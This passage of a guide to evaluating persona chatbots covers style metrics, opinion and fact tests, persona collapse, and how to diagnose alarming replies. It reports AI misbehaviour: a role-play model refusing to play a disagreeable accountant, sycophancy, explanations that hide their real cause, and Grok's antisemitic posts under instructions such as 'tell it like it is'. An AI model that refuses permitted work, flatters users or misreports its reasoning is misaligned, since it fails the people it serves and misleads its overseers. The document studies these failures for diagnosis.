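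Experts also sometimes recognized Dennett's answers by clues that had little to do with philosophy. They did best on the two questions about fellow philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, partly because Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model mostly used surnames. Some of the experts' mistakes had as much to do with Dennett's answers as with the model's. Asked whether a robot could have beliefs, Dennett replied that the best way to make one was still to have a baby. Only five experts chose this answer, while eleven chose one by the model that discussed real robots at MIT. Dennett later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence, because he does ascribe limited beliefs to chess computers. A short answer gives only part of what a person thinks, so a test that treats it as complete will sometimes mark a good imitation wrong.

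The model was much less reliable on opinions and facts than its style suggested. One of its answers was that chimpanzees are very unlikely to be able to suffer and that treating animals humanely is like treating a stone well. Experts rated this answer 1.20 on average for likeness to Dennett. Another answer was that his book *Freedom Evolves* would appear next year. The book had come out in 2003, but one expert still mistook the answer for Dennett's. The model did not produce these answers by copying memorized text. In 3,240 words of its answers, Schwitzgebel and colleagues found only 21 strings of six or more words that also occurred in the training text, and most of them were stock phrases.

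Later models imitate style better. In a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers comparing excerpts chose a fine-tuned GPT-4o over human imitators about three times in four, though the study didn't compare the model with the original authors. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, report that people often found it hard to tell excerpts from simulated public meetings from real ones. Both tests used finished text, and an expert who can ask follow-up questions has a big advantage. Schwitzgebel and colleagues assumed that Dennett experts would have identified their model reliably in a real conversation, partly because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time and would lose the earlier parts of a long conversation. That limit has mostly gone, so testing a current model in conversation would be fairer and more interesting than repeating the original test.

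### Measuring style without human readers

Experts are scarce, and a builder who changes the prompt twice a day can't gather 25 of them to test each version. The builder can use several automatic measures between human tests.

Perplexity, which Kang and colleagues used to compare base and assistant models, also works for a single source person. The builder calculates the fine-tuning loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the person's held-back answers and takes its exponential:

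$$\text{PPL}=e^{\mathcal{L}}$$

In the "Still writing" example, the loss fell from 1.41 to 0.60, which lowers the perplexity from about 4.1 to 1.8. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, but it is hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently. It also measures only how well a model predicts real text, so a model with a good perplexity can still write poor replies of its own.

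To score the replies themselves, Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers, which are programs that learn to sort examples into categories. Their material was 1.72 million words from a Washington appeals court, a Virginia school board and a district council in New Zealand. Software recovered who was speaking from the highlighted name tiles in Zoom recordings. For each speaker $s$, they trained one classifier, $C_s$, to distinguish that person's remarks from everyone else's. The classifier fool rate is the share of the $N_s$ simulated remarks $x_i^{(s)}$ that it accepts as real remarks by $s$:

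$$\text{CFR}(s)=\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\mathbb{I}\left[C_s(x_i^{(s)})=1\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ counts 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A high rate means that the remarks could plausibly be this person's, but several colleagues might talk in much the same way. So a separate classifier, $A$, must name the likeliest speaker of each remark, and speaker attribution accuracy is the share it assigns to the intended one:

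$$\text{SAA}=\frac{\sum_{s}\sum_{i}\mathbb{I}\left[A(x_i^{(s)})=s\right]}{\sum_{s}N_s}$$

The researchers compared models given only a detailed prompt with the same models after fine-tuning on the transcripts. The prompt contained a profile of the speaker, sample remarks and figures such as how often that speaker asked questions. In the versions shown here, labels in the text also marked what each speaker was doing, such as proposing a motion.

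| Model | Perplexity, before and after fine-tuning | Classifier fool rate | Speaker attribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18.3 → 8.2 | 0.26 → 0.53 | 0.11 → 0.20 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 10.4 → 5.9 | 0.38 → 0.59 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 14.5 → 5.7 | 0.36 → 0.61 | 0.15 → 0.33 |

Fine-tuning helped on every measure, but even the best model's remarks were attributed to the right speaker only a third of the time. Random guessing among the school board's seven members would be right 14% of the time. The fine-tuned models had learned to sound like members of a public body, but only partly like particular members. The paper's headline 67% reduction in perplexity also overstates the benefit of fine-tuning. It compares fine-tuned models that had the labels with models that had neither fine-tuning nor labels, and the labels made the words easier to predict even without fine-tuning.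 When both models have the labels, the reduction is between 43% and 61%.

A builder can use these measures for a single person, with two precautions. The comparison texts should come from similar people discussing similar things. If the classifier is trained to tell a novelist's interviews from a tax lawyer's, it can attribute a chatbot's answers to the novelist just because they mention novels. The builder should also run the classifier on real answers from the person that were kept out of training. If it attributes only 70% of those to the person, a chatbot that scores 65% is doing very well.

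Neither classifier shows what is wrong with a reply it rejects. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, address this by counting specific habits. They set target levels of eight features for each of eight invented types of customer, such as an anxious inquirer and a frustrated complainer. The features included questions, hedges ("maybe", "I think"), politeness, fillers such as "um", and words in capitals. One version of the prompt gave these levels as instructions, along with rules against sounding like an assistant. The other described the same customers with adjectives and sample phrases, as most builders do.

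To check whether the habits came out as specified, they compared the order of the targets with the order of the measured rates. Take any two customers. The pair is concordant if the one with the higher target for hedging also hedges more, and discordant if it hedges less. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs, and $T_x$ and $T_y$ pairs that tie only on the target or only on the measured rate, Kendall's tau-b is

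$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_x)(C+D+T_y)}}$$

It is 1 if the orders agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and negative if the model tends to do the opposite of what it was told. A second measure needs no list of habits. It turns each simulated customer's side of a conversation into counts of short letter sequences, then asks how often two conversations by the same customer are more alike than two by different customers:

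$$\text{AUC}=P(\text{sim}_{\text{same}}>\text{sim}_{\text{different}})$$

Here 0.5 means that the customers are indistinguishable and 1 that the program can always separate them.

With GPT-5 mini, replacing descriptions with explicit rates raised tau-b from 0.15 to 0.57 and AUC from 0.45 to 0.64. With Claude Opus 5, tau-b rose from 0.24 to 0.63 and AUC from 0.57 to 0.67. Gemini 3.1 Pro, though strong in other respects, did not respond to the change, and its tau-b stayed near zero. For a persona chatbot, this suggests writing "asks a question in one reply out of five" in the system prompt rather than "inquisitive", and trying several companies' models. The rates don't explain all of the improvement, however. When the researchers removed the rules of conduct, including those against sounding like an assistant, GPT-5 mini lost about two-thirds of its gain in AUC.

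The study has other limits. Its customers were fictional, and a linguist set their targets by hand, whereas a builder can count a real person's habits in the source text. Results for customers defined mainly by what they leave out, such as a busy man who wastes no words, stayed at chance level with every model, so an imitation of a person of few words will probably be hard to verify this way. A chatbot can also meet its targets and still sound absurd. The simulated customers repeated "Thank you so much!" and predictably put their "um" at the start of sentences. Counting therefore helps a builder find missing habits but is a poor way to judge whether the voice sounds natural.

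Many builders skip the counting and use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's replies, to check whether the chatbot is in character. Konnelly and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the best judge model identified the speaker in role-play about 69% of the time, compared with 91% for people. A judge model is useful for sorting thousands of replies if someone who knows the person being imitated checks a sample of its judgments.

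### Testing opinions and choices

The direct way to test whether a model shares a person's opinions is to ask them both the same questions, separately, and count the agreements. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) did this with a little over a thousand Americans. Each participant gave a two-hour interview, which the researchers used to build a simulated version of that person. Both then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire on attitudes and behaviour. People don't answer such surveys identically twice, so the participants took it again two weeks later, and the researchers divided the model's agreement with each person by the person's agreement with themselves. If a woman repeats 80% of her own answers and her simulated version matches 68%, the normalized score is 68/80, or 85%, which is about the average the study reported.

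Any test of opinions should correct for the person's own inconsistency, since an imitation shouldn't have to be more consistent than the original. If the person is dead, the builder can estimate how consistent they were from subjects they discussed in several interviews.

Results from Columbia University in 2025 were less encouraging. Toubia and colleagues built a "digital twin" of each of over 2,000 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins' answers with the humans' across 19 further studies. The twins were about 75% accurate, but so were simulated people built from demographic facts alone. The correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high despite a low correlation because most people answer many questions similarly, so a model that always guesses the typical answer will often be right. Correlation measures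 how well the twins reflect differences between people, such as whether an unusually cautious man has an unusually cautious twin. A persona chatbot is therefore best tested on questions where the source person disagreed with most people of the same age and background.

Surveys don't measure whether the person being imitated would accept the words as their own. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties texted a chatbot called Day for about a month, as they would a friend. Each participant then read answers that an AI had written in their name to two general questions and three they had chosen. Each question had four unlabelled answers: one based on the person's chats, one on their scores in a values questionnaire, one on random values and one on values opposite to theirs. Participants rated each answer from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

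| Basis of the answer | Wealth and responsibility | Community or individual freedom | Participants' own questions | Overall, rescaled to 0–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 | 77% |
| Their questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 | 73% |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 | 51% |
| Opposite values | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 35% |

The 77% should be read alongside the 51%, because answers built on random values still got middling scores. Some participants explained that these answers were nice, or general enough to fit anybody. If a builder shows a novelist only answers from the chatbot that imitates her, and she says they are "quite like me", the builder has learned very little. The novelist should also see answers from a chatbot with no persona, or with somebody else's.

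Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings mixed opinion with style. Some participants agreed with a statement but added that they would never put it that way. One said of the answers, "they sound like me, but they don't really sound like people". It is easy to separate opinion from style by asking both "Would you say this?" and "Would you say it like this?"

People are also too forgiving as judges of their own imitations. In another part of the study, a model filled in the values questionnaire for each participant. It gave one man 2 out of 6 for caring about his country's security because he had never mentioned it in the chats, although he had given himself 5. After reading the model's reasoning, he decided that the model was right and that he just didn't think about it. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have dropped his own answer because the explanation was fluent.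 Either way, his earlier answer is the better benchmark, so the builder should record the source person's opinions before showing them the chatbot's answers.

When the person being imitated is dead, his relatives usually judge the chatbot instead. They know his manner well, but each knows mainly how he spoke to them, and some will prefer a gentler version of him. His recorded statements are better evidence of his opinions, even when they sound less like him to his family.

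### Testing facts

Factual errors are the easiest to score, but people who rate likeness tend to excuse them. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues said it was fair that the model got her personality type wrong, since she had shown it only her quieter side.

A factual test needs three kinds of question. Some have answers in the source text, such as where the person went to school. Others have no recorded answer, and the chatbot should reply that it doesn't remember or would rather not say. The third kind contains a false premise, such as asking what the person enjoyed most about living in Lisbon when she never lived there. A chatbot that does well on the first kind can do badly on the other two, where there is no relevant passage to retrieve.

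Testers should ask the chatbot each question several times, each time in a new conversation, because invented details, such as the name of a childhood dog, tend to change between conversations. They should also ask a fair number of questions about things the person couldn't have known. A chatbot imitating a writer who died in 1982 should not give a view on smartphones unless the operator has decided to let it speculate and tells users so.

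### When the chatbot is too bland

A persona chatbot also misrepresents a difficult person when it makes them pleasant, though this attracts less attention than threats. Assistant training, which rewards a single consistent voice, probably contributes. The standard example became the Historical Figures app, which was released in January 2023 and used a version of GPT-3. It let users talk to simulations of thousands of famous dead people, and its Nazi leaders reportedly expressed regret for the persecution of the Jews. A pupil who believed them would get a false idea of history, without the shock that makes people question an alarming reply.

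In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what they call persona collapse, in which different personas become alike. They described 1,144 fictional people by 26 attributes, such as age, country, occupation and personality, and had eight models fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire as each person. They compared the results with the answers of the 2,058 real Americans in the Columbia collection.

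One of their measures counts how many of the five answer options a population really uses. If $p_c$ is the share of people who choose option $c$ on some item, the effective number of options is

$$E=\frac{1}{\sum_{c=1}^{5}p_c^2}$$

This measure is 5 if all options are equally popular and 1 if everyone gives the same answer. Humans averaged 3.69. The lowest figure was 1.36, from CoSER-Llama-8B, which its developers had fine-tuned on literary characters for role-play. It answered "3", the neutral option, 84% of the time. The general-purpose model it was built from had scored 3.36, so training for role-play had made its characters more alike. But on moral dilemmas, the role-play model used the widest range of answers of the eight models, so one questionnaire isn't enough to establish that a model is bland.

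Models that followed their descriptions closely had the opposite problem: they exaggerated the traits. Researchers often express the gap between two groups as Cohen's $d$, the difference between their averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Personality differences between groups of real people usually come to 0.1 to 0.5, and 2 counts as huge. Every model that reliably ranked its "high" personas above its "low" ones produced an average gap of more than 6, and Qwen3-32B reached 13.7. If the description says someone is sociable, such a model makes him sociable in every answer. A test that only checks whether the chatbot displays the right traits will give this caricature a good score.

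HER-32B, another role-play model, sometimes declined to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against demeaning portrayals. It also refused to play an accountant, partly because he had no education and partly because he was neurotic and disagreeable. The lack of education is a reasonable objection, but his personality is not, since, as Xiao and colleagues point out, such accountants exist. A chatbot built to imitate a difficult man may show a milder form of the same bias, agreeing to speak as him but leaving out his temper.

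These personas were short lists of attributes, and most of the models were small. The study included none of the leading commercial models, so its results can't be assumed to hold for a chatbot that draws on 300 pages of interviews. The method still works well for such a chatbot. The builder sets up personas of two or three other people of similar age and profession on the same model, asks all of them the same questions, and checks whether the source person's answers differ more from theirs than from one another. The most revealing questions are those on which the person was rude, prejudiced or odd.

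### The order of the tests

Before testing the chatbot, the builder should score two other sets of answers on every measure. Answers from the source person that were not used to build the chatbot show the best score a perfect imitation could expect, and answers from the same model without the persona provide a low baseline.

Tests of facts come first, because the questions are easy to write and the errors can usually be fixed by changing the prompt or the search. Tests of opinions come next. In the earlier example, the novelist's held-back interviews contained about 50 answers. Ten replies to each of those questions make 500, which one well-read person can sort in a few days into replies that agree with her record, contradict it or go beyond it. Automatic measures of style come third, since improving the voice matters little if the chatbot says the wrong things. The blind comparison by people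 who know the source person comes last, because it is the slowest and most expensive test and judges who have seen forty of the chatbot's answers can't come to it fresh a second time. Threats and incitement need a much larger set of trials designed to find rare events, and a good score for likeness can't replace those trials.

A chatbot should not be released if it convincingly states the opposite of the person's opinion on a serious subject and does so again when asked afresh. A clumsy style need not delay release, since users will notice it. If the chatbot reverses the opinion in one of ten attempts, roughly one in ten users who raise the subject will hear the person endorse something they rejected, and most of those users won't be able to tell. In the Dennett experiment, one of the model's answers described consciousness as "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". The experts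 rated it 1.20, tied with the remark about the stone as the least like Dennett of all 40. The online participants gave it 3.59 as something a real philosopher might say, well above their average of 3.11 for Dennett's own answers.

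## Finding out why a single reply was alarming

A persona chatbot that scores well for likeness can still frighten someone. Whoever has to explain the reply usually starts with one transcript and an upset user, and the wording rarely reveals the cause. It helps to know how the program picked its words. The Philip K. Dick android is the easiest case to start with because its builders published the original version's method, which a reader can work through by hand.

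### How the 2005 android chose its answers

*Upending the Uncanny Valley*, by Hanson, Olney and colleagues, lists what the team put into the android's software: 14 of Dick's most important works, four volumes of letters, four biographies containing interviews, and 15 other interviews, speeches and short stories. Visitors talked to the android much as an interviewer would, so the team searched Dick's past interviews for questions and answers to reuse.

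To match a visitor's question with this material, the software used latent semantic analysis, or LSA, an older relative of the embedding models that builders now use for retrieval. LSA starts from a large table, $X$, with a row for every word and a column for every passage. Each cell records how often the word occurs in the passage. A standard piece of algebra, the singular value decomposition, then compresses the table:

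$$X\approx U_k\Sigma_kV_k^{\top}$$

Here $k$ is the number of dimensions the builder keeps, usually a few hundred, and each row of $U_k\Sigma_k$ is a vector of $k$ numbers representing one word. Words that appear in similar passages get similar vectors, so "robot" and "android" can have similar vectors even if Dick never used them in the same sentence. The vector for a whole question is roughly the sum of its words' vectors. Word order doesn't change the sum, so "Should people obey robots?" and "Should robots obey people?" get the same vector.

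Suppose, to use invented numbers, that $k$ is only 2, and that words about machines score high on the first number and words about family on the second. (Real dimensions seldom have such tidy meanings.) A visitor asks whether a machine can be alive, and the question gets the vector (3, 1). One old interview answer, about androids, has the vector (4, 2), and another, about Dick's sister, has (1, 3). The cosines are

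$$\frac{3\cdot4+1\cdot2}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{20}}\approx0.99\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{3\cdot1+1\cdot3}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}}=0.60$$

so the answer about androids is the better match. Now suppose the visitor just says "Hi there", and the vector is (0.3, 0.1). It points in exactly the same direction as the first question, so both cosines are unchanged, and the software would greet a stranger with a speech about androids. But this vector is only a tenth as long, because the words carry so little information. The software therefore checked the length first and passed weak questions to a chatterbot, a simpler program with stock replies.

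If the vector was long enough, the software retrieved the 20 interview answers with the highest cosines, along with candidates from its other models. It then estimated how likely each candidate was to be acceptable, and the android spoke the one with the highest estimate. Vice's *The Second (Android) Coming of Philip K. Dick* instead describes this choice as picking the most typical of about twenty responses. Typicality may have been part of the estimate, but Hanson and colleagues give too little detail to be sure. Finally, if the software calculated that the turn was probably unfinished, it extended the answer.

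Each of these steps can cause a different kind of error. The android listened through speech recognition, so a misheard word could change the vector before the search began. A poor match would produce a fluent, sensible answer to a different question. A fault in the last step would affect how long the android talked, regardless of the topic.

### The monologue at Comic-Con

The android did sometimes babble incessantly in answer to a question, and the team built a kill switch, according to Publishers Weekly's *How to Build an Android*, a review of David Dufty's book about the project. PopMatters' *We Can Rebuild Him*, another review of the book, describes the worst occasion, at the Comic-Con convention. David Hanson, who had built the head, struggled to improvise with the malfunctioning robot while Dick's daughters watched from the audience as the likeness of their father talked faster and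 faster.

The rule for extending an answer is a likely cause. Suppose the software judges a turn complete with probability $p$ after each piece of text it adds. The average answer then has $1/p$ pieces, which is two if $p$ is 0.5 and twenty if $p$ is 0.05. If the rule used a fixed cut-off instead, the answer could go on forever. Novels and essays contain few places where the writer stops to let somebody else speak, so a program drawing on them might never find anything that looked like the end of a turn. This explanation fits the published method and the symptom, but without a log from that day it is a guess, and a bug elsewhere could have had the same effect.

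Modern chatbots have a similar weak point because they learn from examples when to produce the token that ends a reply. If a builder fine-tunes a chatbot on a person's essays and forgets to mark where each answer ends, it will ramble from one subject to the next. Most operators set a maximum length, which stops the rambling but can cut a reply off mid-sentence.

### Which android promised a people zoo

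The dates make it unlikely that the android found its "people-zoo" answer in a dark passage of Dick's interviews. Dufty writes in *A Strange Machine* that Hanson lost the original head in December 2005, while taking it from Dallas to Google's headquarters in California. Vice gives the year as 2006, but either way the original had been missing for years when Hanson's company built another. *We Can Re Build You* (2011), a post on a blog about Dick, quotes the company's message of 4 January 2011 welcoming a new Dick robot, sponsored by the Dutch broadcaster VPRO. Engadget's *Flow my tears, the newly-built robotic head of Philip K. Dick said* (2011) carried a video of it eight days later.

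The interview also seems to date from 2011. Daily Dot attributes the clip to a 2011 episode of NOVA, and Electric Literature's *Philip K. Dick Robot Will “Keep You Warm and Safe in My People Zoo”* also dates the interview to that year. A teacher was discussing the clip by 17 November, in *Do Androids Dream of Committing Plagiarism?* (2011). The broadcast may have been PBS's *What's The Next Big Thing?*, an episode about social robots that Georgia Tech (2011) publicised that February, although PBS's summary doesn't mention the android. A crew working in 2011 could only have filmed the rebuilt android, which Vice reports had "a completely different machine intelligence". Emerj's *Screw Electric Sheep! Androids Dream of People Zoos* credits LSA, but it treats the two androids as one machine.

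A better clue is in the answer itself, where the android said, "Even if I evolve into Terminator, I'll still be nice to you." Dick died in 1982, two years before *The Terminator* came out, so the sentence can't have come from his interviews, letters or novels. Either someone else wrote it or a program assembled it from text that wasn't his.

A human scriptwriter most likely wrote the speech. It has a set-up and a punchline, and language models of 2011 could not reliably compose anything so coherent. Hanson Robotics says that its writers supply some of the lines for its later robot Sophia, though that is only an analogy. *ABC Nightline interviews lifelike Hanson robot* (Tobe, 2012) quotes another remark by the rebuilt Dick android that a scriptwriter might have written. The android told ABC's *Nightline* that it felt "like I shouldn't exist outside of a science fiction story". There is also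 some evidence that the software took text from the internet. Both the teacher and Emerj mention an internet connection, but neither explains how it worked.

The reply also depended heavily on the question. The reporter had asked whether robots would take over the world, and almost anyone could have predicted a joke that played along. According to Electric Literature, he laughed, if uncomfortably. So the best-known threat by an imitation of a real person was probably a scripted joke in reply to a leading question. Asking again a few times would have been an easy way to check, since a stored line comes back word for word.

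### Instructions that invite the reply

Chatbots built on large language models rarely use scripted lines. Their replies depend on the text the model has processed, its parameters, the sampling settings and the random draws, so the cause of an alarming reply must have acted through one of these. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, and a long conversation adds to the text. Both can change a chatbot's character in ways that need separate tests. The other causes can all operate in a single exchange with an ordinary model.

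The operator's instructions are the first thing to check, because they affect every user and take a minute to change. Operators who are tired of an assistant's politeness write things like "be provocative", "never refuse" or "never break character". These lines work as intended for most questions, but they make a cruel answer more likely when a user asks about suicide or a hated minority.

The clearest public example is Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in some of its antisemitic posts on 8 July 2025. Grok doesn't imitate a real person, but xAI gave an unusually specific account of the cause in a statement on 12 July. The company said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added outdated instructions to the version of Grok that answers posts on X, and that they stayed active for 16 hours. Its engineers ran ablations, removing or altering parts of the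 instructions to see which ones mattered, and blamed three: to tell it like it is and not worry about offending the politically correct; to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering; and to reply just like a human and keep things engaging. By xAI's account, these instructions led Grok to go along with hateful posts in a thread when it should have refused.

This is plausible, since an instruction to match the tone of a thread is in effect an instruction to sound hateful when the thread is hateful. But xAI published no counts from its experiments. It also had a commercial reason to blame a few lines of text, because it launched a new model, Grok 4, the day after the posts. xAI said that the cause was independent of the underlying model, which ablations on one model can't establish. They can show that Grok would not have written the posts without those lines, but another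 model given the same lines might not have written them. xAI's statement also left out a line in Grok's published instructions about not shying away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI had added that line only days earlier, and deleted it on the day of the posts.

When the instructions are at fault, many unrelated users often start getting similar replies at the same time. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change to its prompt. A user with one odd transcript can't see this pattern, but an operator can find it in minutes by searching its logs for the phrase and sorting the results by time.

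### Questions that leave no calm answer

A question can make a frightening reply likely even if the instructions are harmless. Asked "What will you do to us when the machines take over?", a persona chatbot can reject the premise or play along, and an instruction to stay in character pushes it towards playing along. Assistant models also tend to agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that five leading assistants of the time consistently shifted their answers towards the user's views, and that the human preferences developers use in training partly rewarded this. Newer models may resist better, but anyone investigating a threat should still read the user's last few messages first.

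Some questions have answers that nobody could know. In the documentary *Eternal You* (2024), by Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck, Christi Angel uses Project December to talk with a simulation of Cameroun, her dead first love. The simulation told her that he was in hell. Angel is a Christian, and the reply frightened her badly. She reportedly went back later, and the simulation then told her he was not in hell.

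Project December works from a short description that the user supplies, and no description could include where a dead man is now. Asking where he is presupposes that he is somewhere, and the stories from which a model has learned about the dead offer only a few possibilities, such as heaven, hell, or haunting the living. A model that has to stay in character will pick one of them. On this explanation, the model made hell up, as it might make up the name of a childhood dog. If it had said that he was in a garden, Angel might have found the answer comforting, though it would have been equally unfounded. The contradiction between the two conversations supports this explanation, because if something in the description had made hell the likely answer, the second conversation would probably have repeated it. However, two conversations are very little evidence, and no one seems to have published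 a controlled repetition of the exchange.

### Menace in the source text

Sometimes the threat comes from the source material. A chatbot built on Philip K. Dick's novels draws on many hostile machines and false realities, and one built on a crime writer's work draws on murderers. The investigator should search the source text for the alarming words and then for looser versions of them, since a model usually paraphrases. If the chatbot uses retrieval, the quickest way to find the source is to check the log of retrieved passages.

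If the search finds the words in the speech of a character in a novel, the builder has a labelling problem. If it finds them in the source person's own letters, the imitation is accurate. If it doesn't find them, fiction may still be the cause, because, as Shanahan and colleagues point out, the training data of language models is full of stories in which an AI fights for its survival. A prompt that says "you are an android with the mind of a dead writer" reads like the opening of one of those stories. Changing it to "answer as the writer would have answered in an interview" keeps the writer's role without mentioning an android.

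### Chance

Even a model with sensible instructions and a clean source text gives some probability to continuations that nobody would want. How often it chooses them depends partly on the temperature setting. Before each word, the model computes a score $s_i$ for every possible token. The software turns the scores into probabilities with this formula, where $T$ is the temperature:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

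Dividing by a large $T$ brings the scores closer together, which makes the probabilities more equal. For example, there might be only three possible words, with scores of 4, 2 and 0.

| Temperature | Score 4 | Score 2 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.5 | 75.0% | 19.8% | 5.2% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 makes the least likely word more than three times as common. If a reply contained twenty independent choices like this one, the chance of picking the least likely word at least once would be about 27% at a temperature of 1 and about 66% at 1.5. In a real reply, each choice depends on the earlier ones, which often makes the problem worse. Once the software has drawn "hell" after "I am in", the most likely continuation is a description of hell, so one unlucky draw can produce a whole paragraph that is coherent and looks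 deliberate.

Operators often respond to an alarming reply by lowering the temperature, which works if the alarming word was unlikely. If it was the most likely word, a lower temperature makes it even more likely. In the table, the probability of a threat with a score of 4 would rise from 87% to 98% as the temperature fell from 1 to 0.5. Some commercial services no longer let operators change this setting, at least for their newer models.

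Chance is therefore never a full explanation. The draw was random, but the model had already given the threatening word a probability, and it is worth finding out whether that was 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000.

### Repeating the exchange

To find out why a reply was alarming, the operator reruns the exchange many times under the same conditions. The operator first saves everything the model read before the reply: the system prompt, any retrieved passages, and the conversation up to and including the user's last message. The operator should also record the exact model version, the sampling settings and any filters, because companies update their models and may withdraw old versions at short notice. If the only evidence is a screenshot, the operator should find the conversation in the logs before doing anything else, since people can crop or select what they post.

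A chatbot's explanation of its own alarming reply is at best a hint about what to test, because the explanation is another reply in character, produced in the same way as the first. If the user sounds accusing, the chatbot may well confess to a plan it never had. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested how far such explanations can be trusted. They gave models multiple-choice questions along with worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then leaned towards "(A)" on new questions, and wrote explanations that almost never mentioned the pattern.

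The operator then restarts from the saved text 100 times and collects the next reply each time. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as alarming, for example "announces harm to the user or to other people", and apply that rule to every reply. The wording of the replies is informative even before the alarming ones are counted. If the same sentence keeps recurring, it is probably a quotation or a stored line. If the replies contain many different threats, something in the conditions favours threats in general. If the content changes completely, with hell in one reply and a garden in another, the model is making it up. If the threat never recurs, it was uncommon under these conditions, although 100 runs can easily miss something that happens once in 200.

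After that, the operator changes one thing at a time (the instructions, the wording of the question, the source text, the temperature or the underlying model) and runs another 100. Changing two things at once saves time, but if the threats disappear, nobody will know which change was responsible. For the same reason, fixing the system prompt before investigating is a bad idea unless the operator keeps a copy of the old one.

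It also helps to send the user's last message as the first message of a new conversation and compare the replies. If the threats don't appear, the earlier part of the original conversation contributed to them, and the investigation turns to drift.

Ordinary users can repeat a question and reword it, but they usually can't see the instructions or the retrieved passages, and many services carry information over from earlier conversations. Someone who gets the same threat five times out of five can rule out chance, but still can't tell whether the threat came from the operator, the source text or their own chat history.

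### A worked example with invented counts

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that speaks as a dead crime novelist. A reader asks, "What will you do to us when the machines take over?" and the chatbot answers, "I will begin with the weak. One should always begin with the weak." The reader posts the exchange, and the publisher's engineer saves it and starts testing. Two colleagues label the replies without knowing which version of the chatbot produced each one. The counts in this table are invented.

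| What the engineer changed | Alarming replies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34 |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 31 |
| Another company's model | 29 |
| One retrieved passage removed | 15 |
| "Be provocative" deleted from the instructions | 12 |
| Neutral question, original passages kept | 11 |
| Neutral question, new search for passages | 2 |

The first row already disposes of bad luck as an explanation, since about one reader in three who asked this question in these conditions would have received a threat. To judge the other rows, the engineer needs to know how much two counts can differ by accident. With shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ from $n$ runs each, a common measure is

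$$z=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}}$$

and values below about 2 are easily due to chance. For the lower temperature, $z$ is about 0.5, and for the other company's model it is about 0.8, so neither change made a detectable difference. The similar result from another model suggests that the trouble is mainly in the text, which both models read. Had the other model produced no threats, the engineer would have looked harder at the original one, and at any fine-tuning in particular.

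Removing one passage brought the count down to 15 ($z$ of about 3.2). The passage was a murderer's speech from one of the novels, and the search had retrieved it because it shared words like "weak" and "take" with the conversation. Nothing in the passage indicated to the model that a murderer was speaking. Deleting "be provocative" brought the count down to 12 ($z$ of about 3.8). The difference between 15 and 12 is far too small to say which of these mattered more.

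The last two rows show why changing the wording needs care. When the engineer replaced the question with "What do you think about the future of machines?", the software searched for matching passages as usual, so the passages changed too. The murderer's speech was no longer among them, and only 2 replies were alarming. The engineer then repeated the neutral question with the original passages forced in, and 11 replies were alarming. So the loaded question contributed a good deal on its own, and part of its effect came through the search.

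The publisher can't stop readers from asking loaded questions, but it can remove the speech and the instruction. With both gone, the engineer gets 5 alarming replies out of 100 to the original question. That is roughly the number expected if the two changes act independently, since $34\times\frac{15}{34}\times\frac{12}{34}\approx5$. Labeling every passage from the novels with its speaker is a better repair than deleting one speech, which leaves the other murderers' speeches in the index. The engineer should then run the test again, since a label might help less than a deletion.

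This would have been much harder with a rare reply. If the unchanged version had produced 2 threats in 100, no change could have lowered the count by enough to notice. Telling a rate of 2% from a rate of 1% takes over two thousand runs of each version. If the engineer can see the model's probabilities, she can feed it the exact sentence instead of waiting for the threat to occur, and multiply the probabilities of the sentence's words, with and without the suspect instruction. Suppose the natural logarithm of the result is −30 with the instruction and −36 without it. The instruction then made that sentence about 400 times as likely, because $e^6\approx403$. This measures only one of the many threats the model might have written, so the engineer should try several.

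The probabilities of the individual words are often more useful than their product, because they show where the reply changed direction. The first three words of "I am in hell" could begin many different replies. If the model then gave "hell" a probability of 2%, the family was probably unlucky, and a lower temperature would make the reply rarer. If the probability was 45%, something in the prompt, the question or the model's training made the word likely, and other families who ask will probably see it too.

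## Checking whether training on a character changed the model's other behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a novelist's interviews to teach it how she talks can also change its advice on subjects she never mentioned, such as wiring or medicine. Tests of how well the model imitates her won't reveal this, because they cover her life and opinions. Rerunning one alarming exchange won't reveal it either, because a change in the model's parameters can affect any conversation.

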